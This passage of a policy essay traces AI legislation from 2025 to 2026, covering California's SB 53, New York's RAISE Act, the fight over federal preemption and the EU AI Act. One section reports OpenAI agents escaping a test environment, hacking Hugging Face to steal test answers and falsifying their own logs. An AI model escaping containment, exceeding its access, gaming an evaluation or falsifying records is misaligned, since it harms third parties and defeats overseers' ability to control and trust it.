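In early September, days before the final votes, he made further concessions, removing a requirement for independent audits from 2030 and cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) likewise described the changes as a response to opponents' concerns.

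| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take reasonable measures to prevent critical harm | Publish a safety plan of the company's own design and follow it |
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut a model down | No requirement |
| Outside audits | Yearly | None |
| Oversight | A new state board with power to issue regulations | Reports to the Office of Emergency Services |
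| Largest penalty | 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30 percent for repeat offenses | $1 million per violation |

SB 1047's largest penalties would have applied to violations that led to harm or an imminent threat. For a model that used $100 million of computing, they would have been $10 million for a first offense and $30 million for a repeat, and ten times as high for a model that used $1 billion. Under SB 53, the maximum penalty is $1 million regardless of the model, which is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for the smallest company subject to it.

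SB 53 kept protection for whistleblowers, but only for employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices a danger has to rely on the state's older, more general whistleblower law. The September amendments also removed contractors, so outside testers are not covered. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticizes the law for these exclusions.

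### Who backed SB 53

Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: Encode Justice, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. Its supporters included the state labor federation, the service workers' union SEIU, a council of ironworkers, parents' groups and privacy groups. SAG-AFTRA was not on the committee's list of supporters, although the committee warned that some groups might not have updated their positions.

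The text of SB 53 gave the unions little for their own members. It sets up a 14-seat panel to plan a public computing center called CalCompute, with three seats for labor organizations. The panel must consider how the center could give priority to current public employees, but the panel depends on the legislature for funding.

Anthropic also endorsed SB 53. It wrote that the bill would formalize practices that it and several competitors already followed, and that without a law, competition might lead companies to cut back on safety and disclosure. The match manufacturers of 1910 had a similar reason to want a common rule, but they faced a real extra cost, whereas Anthropic was already publishing most of what SB 53 requires. Wiener had earlier amended SB 1047 to address Anthropic's complaints, after which the company wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". Google, Meta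 and OpenAI opposed that bill.

On September 24, organizations that had campaigned against the harms of social media asked Newsom to sign SB 53. In a letter published by Encode (2025), they argued that policymakers had failed to act when social media was new and should not repeat the mistake. Newsom signed the bill five days later.

### Labor's bill on automated managers

The state labor federation's own priority was SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act". It would have barred employers from relying solely on software to discipline or fire workers, and required them to give employees and job applicants written notice when software helped make such decisions. Lorena Gonzalez, the federation's president, argued that "bosses should have souls" (BenefitsPRO, 2025). The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, counted more than 550 monitoring and management products on the market and warned that some had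 caused employers to fire people by mistake.

The Assembly passed SB 7 by 45 to 17 and the Senate by 28 to 9. Newsom vetoed it on October 13, 2025, two weeks after he signed SB 53. He agreed that unregulated software could hurt workers but objected to "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools" (quoted in the National Law Review). Mintz's *Newsom Nixes No Robo Bosses Act* (2025) reports that he also said forthcoming privacy regulations partly covered the problem.

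SB 7's penalties were much smaller than SB 53's, but the bill would have covered employers in every industry, while SB 53 covered only a handful of AI developers. Duane Morris' *Robo Boss Rejection* (2025) puts SB 7's penalties at $500 per violation, with no right for workers to sue. If each missing notice counted as a violation, an employer that failed to notify 10,000 workers could have owed $5 million.

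### The hack that nobody had to report

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. That summer, a group of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that pursue a goal without step-by-step supervision, escaped an internal test by using a software flaw to reach the internet. About 700 of them took part in hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in an attempt to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test that OpenAI had given them.

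SB 53 requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days. But an official from the Office of Emergency Services testified at an Assembly hearing on August 10 that this hack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. This restriction came partly from bargaining over the bill, as the September 2025 amendments limited some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm.

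The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, and this provision does not require an injury. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents had falsified parts of their own activity logs during a test of hacking, not deception, so the state's reading is open to argument.

Wiener, who was running for Congress at the time, said that SB 1047 would have covered the hack. That is plausible, because the bill would have required a report within 72 hours of certain incidents that raised the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. OpenAI could still have argued that stealing test answers raised no such risk. The bill's audits are a stronger argument for it. Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, were able to investigate the hack only because OpenAI gave them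 access, and they agreed to look at just 18 days and not to judge how well the company had responded.

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, called for a stronger SB 53. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with the law. The public may learn more from the state's first yearly summaries of incident and whistleblower reports, due on January 1, 2027. By then, the Department of Technology must also recommend whether to change which models and companies the law covers, but it cannot tighten the rule itself, as the members of the ozone treaty can.

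In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi et al. (2026) call SB 53 a critical first step but want California to make sure that companies report enough about serious incidents. The law was meant partly to produce evidence for later rules, but some of the most useful evidence so far about frontier AI going wrong has come from incidents that the law did not require anyone to report.

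### Copyright disclosure stalls

SAG-AFTRA did not win every bill it sponsored. In March 2025 it joined the Concept Art Association and the National Association of Voice Actors in presenting AB 412, another Bauer-Kahan bill. The bill required developers of generative AI to document the copyrighted material they trained on and to let copyright holders find out whether their work was included. Bauer-Kahan stressed that it did not require anyone to pay copyright holders.

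The bill passed the Assembly by 45 to 16 in May 2025, but no Senate committee voted on it until June 2026. Two committees then approved it, the second by 12 to 0. Alajaji (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, called it "a solution in search of a problem" and argued that federal copyright law overrides such state rules.

On August 3 the Senate Appropriations Committee put AB 412 on its suspense file, a list of bills with significant costs that the committee can kill without a public vote on each. On August 13 it held the bill there (CalMatters, *AB 412*), ending the bill's chances for the session.

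### Did union support change the outcome?

Union support does a poor job of separating the bills that became law from those that failed.

| Bill | Union support | Who would have had to comply | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 2602 | SAG-AFTRA | Companies hiring performers | Law |
| AB 1836 | SAG-AFTRA | Users of dead performers' likenesses | Law |
| SB 1047 | SEIU, and SAG-AFTRA after passage | Developers of the largest AI models | Vetoed |
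| SB 53 | Labor federation, SEIU | The same developers, with lighter duties | Law |
| SB 7 | Labor federation | Employers in every industry | Vetoed |
| AB 412 | SAG-AFTRA | Developers of generative AI | Died in committee |

The burden on industry fits these outcomes better. The major studios had already accepted consent and payment for replicas in their contract with SAG-AFTRA, so AB 2602 required little more of them. SB 53 mostly put into law practices that leading AI companies said they already followed. SB 1047 and SB 7 would have changed how companies operated.

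What businesses said before the outcomes were known suggests that the failed bills were the costly ones. Those statements are better evidence than an analyst's judgment in hindsight, which knowing the outcomes can easily bias. The state Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 1047 and SB 7, and it thanked Newsom for vetoing both. It asked for more amendments to SB 53 but did not oppose the bill outright. However, this comparison covers only six bills, and Newsom had his own reason to sign SB 53, since rejecting a bill based on advice he had commissioned would have been awkward.

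The labor movement may have mattered more in the legislature. SB 7 passed both houses despite business opposition, which suggests that unions could win Democratic legislators' votes but not the governor's signature. There is no similar evidence for SB 53. The Senate passed an early version 37 to 0, and Bauer-Kahan's committee approved a version stronger than the final one 10 to 0, so the bill hardly needed any votes the unions might have won at those stages.

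Judged by the text of the laws, SAG-AFTRA got what it had asked for on digital replicas, while the safety advocates got disclosure without the audits, shutdown requirement or heavy penalties they had first sought. Enforcement is harder to compare. AB 2602 makes certain contract clauses unenforceable, so performers can rely on it without waiting for a regulator to act, but this also means that no agency counts how often it helps them.

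The union's priorities have stayed close to its members' work. It welcomed SB 683, another law on performers' likenesses, which Newsom signed in October 2025. In March 2026 it announced that it "strongly supports" the Trump administration's framework for AI, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA ‘Strongly Supports’ Trump’s AI Policy Framework, Says Members ‘Deserve Protection’*. The administration wanted federal rules to replace many state AI laws, but a union that mainly wants control over voices and likenesses can accept that trade-off more easily than a group that depends on laws like SB 53.

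### New York and Illinois

New York enacted its AI laws in much the same order as California. In December 2025 Governor Kathy Hochul signed two bills that SAG-AFTRA had supported, one on AI-generated performers in advertisements and one on the likenesses of dead people. Later that month she signed the RAISE Act, a frontier AI bill written by Assemblymember Alex Bores. More than 150 parents had asked her to sign it without changes, much as the social media campaigners had written to Newsom about SB 53.

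She negotiated changes anyway. The bill the legislature passed in June allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The final law is much closer to SB 53. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), by the trade publication The Paypers, reports that the law takes effect in January 2027 and caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million. But the law kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is much stricter than California's 15 days.

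Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026, when the largest developers already faced similar duties in California and would soon face them in New York. Its disclosure rules therefore added relatively little to what those companies had to do. But according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is also the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. California's advocates had lost an audit requirement twice, first when Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and then in the September amendments to SB 53.

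## The fight over federal override of state AI laws in 2025 and 2026

California, New York and Illinois can enforce their frontier AI laws unless Congress preempts them. Many technology companies want preemption because one federal rule, or none, would be easier to deal with than 50 state rules. In 2025 child-safety groups, performers, unions, privacy groups and AI safety advocates opposed it. But they were protecting different state laws, so supporters of preemption could try to win some of them over with side offers, like the landlords' contract in the smoke-alarm example, that gave them a federal version of whatever they cared about most.

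### A compromise that lasted a day

In May 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation to the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a large tax and spending bill. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the moratorium covered almost any law that would "limit," "restrict" or "regulate" AI models or automated decision systems, but exempted laws that made AI easier to use. Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, rewrote the moratorium as a condition for receiving federal broadband money. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors objected to the idea.

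Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, objected too. Her state has a large music industry and in 2024 passed a law against AI imitations of people's voices. Cruz said his proposal would not affect copyright laws such as Tennessee's, according to Privacy Daily's *Cruz Says AI Moratorium Won't Impact Tennessee Copyright Law* (2025). On June 29 he and Blackburn agreed on a five-year version with exceptions for state laws on children's online safety and on people's names, voices and likenesses. The exceptions did not mention privacy or catastrophic risk.

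A state law qualified for the exceptions only if it did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, so a company could have challenged a child-safety law by arguing that it was too costly to follow.

Blackburn abandoned the deal the next day. In a statement reprinted in *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down*, she warned that technology companies could continue to "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". She said Congress should not block state laws until it had passed the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) and an online privacy framework. Early on July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

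The vote count makes the moratorium look less popular than it was. Cruz voted to remove it once it had no chance of passing, and a vote on the compromise a day earlier would probably have been much closer. Blackburn turned the offer down mainly to protect children and performers, but her decision also helped AI safety advocates, who had been offered nothing. Three months later, Newsom signed SB 53, which a moratorium would have made costly for California to enforce.

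### Offers to children's groups and performers

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also told White House officials to recommend a federal law preempting state rules that conflicted with the administration's AI policy. The proposed law was to leave in place state rules on child safety, data centers, and how state governments buy and use AI. These exceptions applied only to the recommendation, so the task force could still sue a state over a child-safety law.

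The exception for child safety addressed the most popular objection to the moratorium, and the other two exceptions mattered to governors and state legislators. Performers, privacy groups and AI safety advocates got no exception.

The White House made its offer to performers in March 2026, when its recommendations to Congress suggested a federal law against unauthorized digital replicas. SAG-AFTRA's support for the plan is the best evidence that any of these offers won over a partner.

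That month Blackburn released her own bill, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. She promoted it as protection for children, creators, conservatives and communities. It included KOSA and the NO FAKES Act, a bill on digital replicas. It would also have replaced state laws on catastrophic risk from frontier AI with federal duties for developers and a federal program to test advanced systems. Safety advocates would have gained something from the bill, but Blackburn wasn't mainly trying to win their support.

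In June the White House and Blackburn began negotiating a package. Axios' *Scoop* reported that the administration would support some of Congress's technology bills in exchange for preemption of some state AI laws. Blackburn's spokesperson listed the Senate version of KOSA, the NO FAKES Act and age verification, and said the package would not be a "blanket" preemption of state laws on AI or child safety.

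KOSA would require online platforms to take reasonable care to prevent certain harms to minors. The Senate passed an earlier version by 91 to 3 in 2024, but the House never voted on it. Age verification rules would require websites or app stores to check their users' ages. Many privacy groups oppose them because adults might also have to submit identity documents or face scans.

The spokesperson's list did not include the privacy framework that Blackburn had demanded a year earlier. It also had nothing on frontier safety, though Trump had just signed an order creating voluntary tests of frontier models. The package offered laws that child-safety groups and performers had sought for years. Privacy groups would have lost some state laws and faced a requirement many of them disliked.

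### Cruz blocks the NO FAKES Act

While these talks went on, the NO FAKES Act was advancing separately. Its sponsors introduced a revised version on May 20, 2026 (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*, 2026). The bill would give everyone a federal right over their own voice and visual likeness. People and companies could be liable for distributing an unauthorized replica, and a platform could be liable for hosting one if it knew the person had not consented (S&P Global, 2026). Platforms would also have to take such replicas down (Roll Call, *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee*, 2026).

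The film and recording industries and several large technology companies backed the bill, and the Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on June 18. Performers therefore had little reason to accept preemption in exchange for a replica law, since they seemed likely to get one anyway.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that the bill could hurt the performers it was meant to protect. Performers could license their likenesses to film studios or record labels, and the foundation thought the bill's limits on such deals were too weak, according to Complete Music Update (2026). Authors in the 18th century had much the same problem with booksellers.

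On September 30 Blackburn tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which skips the vote unless a senator objects, and Cruz objected. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), which retells a Politico report, says he feared that the bill might apply to satire or the AI-generated images that Trump posts. He had voted for it in committee, where he also asked whether it protected parody well enough. Chris Coons, a Democratic sponsor, called the bill "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is".

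During the summer, Cruz had also hurt the larger package by telling Trump in the Oval Office that it had no realistic path through the Senate. The landlords in the smoke-alarm example could pay the makers with their own money, but the White House was offering laws that only Congress could pass. A partner that dropped its opposition to preemption in return for KOSA or the NO FAKES Act might not have gotten either bill.

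The Senate has been more willing to pass narrower protections for likenesses. In January 2026 it passed a bill that would let victims of sexually explicit deepfakes sue the people who make or share them (Steptoe, 2026). Cruz wrote an earlier law that made it a crime to publish such images without consent, and in September he called it the only major AI bill this Congress had enacted.

### The Great American AI Act

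Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, made an offer aimed at AI safety advocates on June 4, 2026, when they released a draft of the Great American AI Act in the House. The bill would have created federal safety rules for frontier AI and prevented states from regulating the development of AI models for three years.

The draft took most of its safety rules from the laws in California, New York and Illinois. The largest developers would have had to publish and follow plans for handling catastrophic risks, report serious incidents and hire outside reviewers. The Future of Privacy Forum compared the draft with the state laws:

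| | State laws | June 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Outside review | Yearly audits in Illinois from 2028 | Federally licensed reviewers within a year of passage, then every six months |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and Illinois | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation in California, up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois | $1 million per violation, with each day counted separately |
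| Incidents that harm nobody | Some do not count | No actual harm required |
| A model that deceives its developer to evade controls | Can count as an incident | Not listed as an incident |

It is hard to say whether the draft or the state laws had harsher penalties. The draft capped the fine for a continuing violation at $1 million a day, so a single violation that lasted 30 days could have cost a company $30 million. But under the state laws, a company could perhaps face several fines for what it did in one day.

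The two rows on incidents matter because of the hack of Hugging Face that summer, which California officials decided OpenAI did not have to report. The draft did not require that anyone be hurt for an incident to count, so it might have covered the hack. But it left out SB 53's rule on deceptive models, which was the strongest basis for requiring a report.

The draft also authorized $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models. The center's budget was $15 million, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). This money was one of the draft's clearest gains for safety advocates, because no state law could have provided a federal testing agency. State attorneys general would also have helped enforce the federal rules, so the rules could have been enforced even under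 a president who disliked them.

For other groups, the draft mainly left their state laws alone. It preserved rules on how people use AI products, along with general laws on privacy, copyright, civil rights, workplaces and child sexual abuse material. Rights holders would have lost a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Workers would have gained a right to 60 days' notice of a mass layoff in which AI was a substantial factor. Privacy groups would have gained nothing new, but the draft threatened far fewer of their state laws than the 2025 moratorium had.

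### Why safety groups said no

Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that industry, civil society and labor groups all objected to the draft. The most prominent AI safety organizations also objected. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, runs Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which lobbies for AI safety rules. He complained that the draft turned a floor for state laws into a ceiling, and he called preemption a "generational mistake". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that ARI had begun running advertisements in Trahan's home state a few days earlier, before the text was public.

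Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft for addressing catastrophic risk and loss of control. But he thought it offered too little protection to justify preemption and pointed out that many states had done far more on child safety and consumer protection.

The draft would have kept most of those state laws, so these objections were partly unfair, but it did not clearly keep all of them. A state law telling companies how to offer a chatbot to children is a rule about use. If the law also requires companies to train the chatbot differently, a court might call that a rule about development and strike it down. The Future of Privacy Forum noted that many state laws mix rules about use and development.

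Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks the safety groups rejected the draft largely because of their alliances. In *The Flood*, he describes the coalition they joined in 2025 to defeat the moratorium, which included labor unions, child-safety groups and right-wing populists. Most of these allies would never trade state laws for narrow rules on frontier AI, so a safety group that took the deal would have had to break with them. Leicht says the safety groups also believed that waiting would help them, since state laws were spreading and voters were paying more attention to AI.

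ARI's advertisements are his best evidence. By his account, they left out the draft's safety provisions and linked preemption to civil rights violations, murders and school shootings. One showed a candlelight vigil for dead children. ARI cares most about catastrophic risk, yet it used its allies' arguments to attack a bill on catastrophic risk. It may have done so only because those arguments were more likely to persuade Massachusetts voters, but the advertisements would have made it awkward for ARI to support a similar bill later.

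Leicht liked the draft but admits it was probably never going to pass. He worries more about the lesson for politicians who care about AI safety but disagree with the coalition about copyright, privacy or technology regulation in general. They may decide that proposing a compromise will only get them attacked.

The strongest evidence against his explanation comes from the Institute for Law & AI, a research organization. It called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework for frontier AI but still thought Congress should not pass it as written. It wanted narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers. The institute had no coalition of unions and parents to hold together, yet it reached much the same conclusion as the lobbyists, so the draft's own faults were enough to justify rejecting it. The alliances may better explain why some groups rejected it so loudly and with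 so little interest in what it offered.

### The FRONTIER Act

Seven weeks after releasing the draft, Trahan and Obernolte introduced a new version of its frontier safety provisions as the FRONTIER Act. The bill would set stricter duties for larger developers and create an under secretary of commerce for AI security. According to PolicyRisk, a site that summarizes bills, companies could owe up to $10 million for violating an emergency order, and violators could face up to ten years in prison.

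The new bill would preempt much less state law than the June draft, which would have blocked any state law aimed specifically at developing AI models. It would stop states from adding duties on catastrophic risks in only three areas: risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. Trahan's office said states would keep their authority over child safety, privacy and consumer protection. California's law on training data would probably survive too, since it has little to do with catastrophic risks.

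Public Knowledge, a consumer group that works on technology policy, had opposed the June draft because of its preemption clause. It now called the FRONTIER Act "the best proposal (so far)", according to a release from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*. Another release from her office, *What They’re Saying*, collected praise from safety organizations. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI described the bill as "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction". Encode, a sponsor of SB 53, called it meaningfully better than the draft but said some important issues remained. Leicht thought it was "actually worth going for". The Alliance for Secure AI, which had opposed the June draft, called the new version "the strongest federal frontier bill to date", though not perfect. The release did not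 quote ARI.

These reactions suggest that the 2025 coalition could accept some trades. Public Knowledge and the Alliance for Secure AI both objected to preemption in June, then praised the bill after its sponsors narrowed the preemption clause.

However, the narrower clause helped the safety groups' allies more than it protected the safety groups' own state laws. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law require risk disclosures, incident reports or audits, and federal rules would still override state laws in those areas. In exchange, safety advocates were supposed to get stronger federal rules. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which works on independent audits, warned that if preemption began before the federal rules were ready, there could be a period with neither state nor federal rules. It asked the sponsors to keep state laws in force until their replacements were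 working.

On November 19 Trahan released a section-by-section summary of an updated FRONTIER Act and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. If the final text matches the summary, stronger state laws would stay in force and federal rules would be a minimum, which is close to what Carson had demanded in June. New York, for example, could keep its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents even if the federal one were longer.

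### Did refusal improve the terms?

The results of the November 3 midterm elections cannot explain the July changes, which came more than three months earlier. The sponsors said they had narrowed preemption in response to comments. The texts support this account, since the change closely matches Public Knowledge's earlier objection.

It is less clear that the safety groups had to refuse so publicly. Trahan and Obernolte had called their text a discussion draft and asked for comments, and people who release such drafts often expect to make concessions. Public Knowledge opposed the draft but offered to help fix it, while ARI ran advertisements against one of the two lawmakers. In her office's release on Public Knowledge's endorsement, Trahan called the group's "good-faith feedback" a big reason for the bill's strength. She had little reason to credit the advertisements, but they may still have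 added to the pressure.

The sponsors had other reasons to revise the bill. Axios had reported in June that AI legislation was unlikely to advance through their draft, because the White House was working with Blackburn. They needed new supporters, and safety and consumer groups were available. The OpenAI agents' escape became public in the week they introduced the FRONTIER Act. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who sponsored the bill, cited the escape in *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*. The escape became public too late to explain seven weeks of work on preemption, though it may have made the emergency powers easier to defend.

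Fear of the safety movement's money is a weaker explanation for the July changes. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, lost a Democratic primary for Congress that June even though safety donors spent $19 million supporting him, by Leicht's estimate. The industry's political committee had spent heavily against him. Leicht thinks politicians mostly learned from the fight to avoid the subject.

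The November update is harder to explain because it came 16 days after the elections, when politicians in both parties knew who would control the next Congress and could judge whether to compromise or wait. But safety groups had been asking since July for better protection of state laws, so the sponsors may have agreed to the change before the elections. Drafts from September and October would help show which happened. If a September draft already protected the stronger state laws, the elections did not cause the change.

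Offers from the Senate also improved. In June 2025, the proposed preemption of state AI laws included no frontier safety measures. In September 2026, senators were negotiating a bill that would override state AI laws but also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block the release of unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which relays a Reuters report. The power to block releases would be stronger than anything in SB 53.

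This supports the safety groups' bet that waiting would bring better offers, although the improvement may be due more to alarming incidents than to their tactics. Waiting also means that any requirements start later, even if the drafts improve. If the June draft had become law that month, the first federally licensed reviews would have been due by June 2027. A bill that passes in 2027 would probably delay them until 2028. Someone who expects dangerous AI systems within a few years might prefer a weaker law that starts earlier to a stronger one that starts later.

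### The bills in December 2026

None of the federal proposals had become law by early December, so only their texts can be compared with what each partner wanted.

| Proposal | What it offered in return for preemption | Last major step |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year moratorium | Exceptions for laws on children and likenesses | Senate removed the moratorium, July 2025 |
| TRUMP AMERICA AI Act | KOSA, NO FAKES Act, federal duties for AI developers | Draft released, March 2026 |
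| White House package | KOSA, NO FAKES Act, age verification | Stalled, summer 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | Frontier safety rules | Sponsors reworked its safety provisions into the FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Stronger frontier safety rules | Updated summary released, November 2026 |
| Senate draft | Duty of care, power to block unsafe models | In negotiation, September 2026 |
| NO FAKES Act by itself | Not part of a trade | Cruz blocked it on the Senate floor, September 2026 |

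House leaders have been slow to schedule votes on AI legislation. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). On September 16, ten House members from both parties, including Trahan and Obernolte, asked their leaders to act before a catastrophe. In their letter, quoted in *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026), they called recent incidents "warning shots".

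Any bill that Congress has not passed by January 3, 2027, will expire and have to be reintroduced. The RAISE Act and the Illinois law take effect two days earlier. Safety advocates who accept a later offer of preemption would therefore be giving up rules that companies in three states already have to follow.

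## The EU AI Act and Britain's delayed AI bill, where privacy groups and rights holders shaped the agenda

Congress had passed none of these bills by December 2026, but the European Union had passed the AI Act in 2024, which gave privacy groups, rights holders and AI safety advocates each something they wanted. It restricts police use of facial recognition, makes AI developers disclose some of what they train on, and sets safety duties for the most capable models. Britain's government promised a frontier AI law in 2024 but still had not introduced one by December 2026. It spent much of that time fighting rights holders over copyright, which may have kept it from introducing the safety bill.

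### Three demands on one law

An EU law begins with a proposal from the European Commission. The elected European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then each take a position and negotiate a common text. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, Parliament adopted its position in June 2023, and the negotiators reached a deal that December.

Privacy and digital-rights groups wanted to ban biometric surveillance, in which software identifies people in public by their faces or other physical traits. Rights holders wanted AI developers to respect copyright and disclose which works they had trained on. Safety advocates such as the Future of Life Institute wanted duties on general-purpose models. The Commission's draft based its rules on what an AI system was for, with the strictest for "high-risk" uses such as hiring and policing, so it barely covered models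 with no particular purpose.

| Demand | Commission, 2021 | Parliament, 2023 | Final law, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban biometric surveillance | Ban on live identification by police, with three exceptions | Full ban on live identification; searches of recordings only for serious crimes and with a judge's approval | Ban on live identification by police, with three exceptions (Article 5); conditions on searches of recordings (Article 26) |
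| Respect copyright and disclose training data | Nothing | Public summary of copyrighted training data | Copyright policy and public summary of all training content (Article 53) |
| Duties on the most capable models | Nothing | Risk assessment for all foundation models | Testing, incident reports and security for models with "systemic risk" (Articles 51 and 55) |

The two demands the Commission had ignored did better than the one it had partly met. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 probably explains much of this, since it made general-purpose models and their training data a public issue a few months before Parliament voted.

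### Exceptions for the police

The final law departed from Parliament's position on live identification, according to Biometric Update's *Real-time remote biometrics banned in EU with final green light for AI*. Police may use it to look for missing people and victims of crimes such as kidnapping, or to prevent a terrorist attack or a "specific, substantial and imminent threat" to someone's life. The last exception, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*, lets them find suspects in certain crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

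The 2021 draft had much the same exceptions, but it covered 32 kinds of crime, compared with 16 in the final law, and a crime needed to carry a maximum sentence of only three years to qualify. The final law also requires a court or an independent authority to approve each use, although in an emergency police can start first and request approval within 24 hours. The exceptions apply in a country only once its legislature adopts them, and a country can choose stricter rules. Rights groups complained that the exceptions watered down the ban, according to Biometric Update's *All eyes on AI Act exemptions as ban on high-risk AI systems*.

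The ban also covers only live identification. Police need one of the exceptions to scan the faces in a crowd as it passes, but they only have to meet the weaker conditions in Article 26 if they film the crowd and run the faces through a database the next day. In March 2025, Hungary's parliament let police use facial recognition to identify people at banned Pride marches. Rights groups said this violated the Act, since attending a march is nothing like the crimes it lists. But the ban may not apply if the police compare the pictures only afterward.

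Privacy groups won some bans that the 2021 draft had left out. The Act prohibits companies from scraping faces from the internet or security cameras to build recognition databases. It also prohibits software that infers people's emotions at work or school, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. The Article 5 bans have applied since February 2, 2025, according to the German federal regulator's page *Prohibited practices*.

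### A summary instead of a list

A 2019 EU copyright directive already let companies copy lawfully accessible works for analysis unless the owner had opted out. The AI Act kept this rule rather than requiring companies to ask permission. Article 53 requires the developer of any general-purpose model to have a policy for respecting opt-outs and to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content.

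Rights holders had wanted to know which works a developer had used, but the Commission's July 2025 template for the summary requires less detail. Developers must name their large public datasets and list the internet domains they took the most material from, generally the top 10 percent. A newspaper can therefore probably learn that a developer scraped its website, but a novelist whose stories are on her own small site probably cannot. A photographer probably cannot tell from a large photo library's entry whether the developer used his pictures.

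The safety duties apply to fewer companies. Article 51 presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to test it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

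Safety advocates nearly lost these duties. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding rules on such models with codes of conduct, after lobbying by European AI companies, including the French developer Mistral. Parliament insisted on binding rules, and the final law kept them for the largest models.

### Did the campaigns cooperate?

Privacy groups, rights holders and safety groups could only loosely be called a mixed-motive coalition. In 2021, European Digital Rights, a network of privacy and digital-rights groups, organized a statement on fundamental rights by more than 100 civil society organizations. Authors, publishers and record companies issued their own statements about training data. There is little sign that either the privacy groups or the rights holders planned their campaigns with the safety groups, and each demand ended up in a different part of the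 law.

*AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2023) examines 505 submissions to a public consultation the Commission held in 2020. Every type of organization was worried about AI and supported some mandatory rules. Businesses were less worried than nonprofit groups, unions and research institutes, and wanted looser rules, especially in countries with strong AI industries. Many groups therefore wanted regulation before any of them had seen a draft. But the study counts every company as a business, so a record company would be in the same category as an AI developer. This would have hidden the dispute over training data that broke out a few years later.

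Parliament was mainly responsible for combining the groups' demands. In the final talks, negotiators settled the main rules for general-purpose models first and then turned to police surveillance, one of the largest stumbling blocks according to Biometric Update's *EU’s provisional AI Act deal limits remote biometrics use after marathon negotiation*. Parliament kept most of what rights holders and safety advocates wanted but gave up the full biometric ban that privacy groups sought. It may have traded the ban for those other demands, but national governments had wanted police exceptions all along, and Parliament might have had to concede them anyway.

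These groups wanted different articles in the law, whereas the partners in the smoke-alarm example were bargaining over a single number. A stricter rule on facial recognition did not harm a record company, so the groups could all support the law without agreeing on much. They also had little reason to defend one another's articles.

### Signing one chapter out of three

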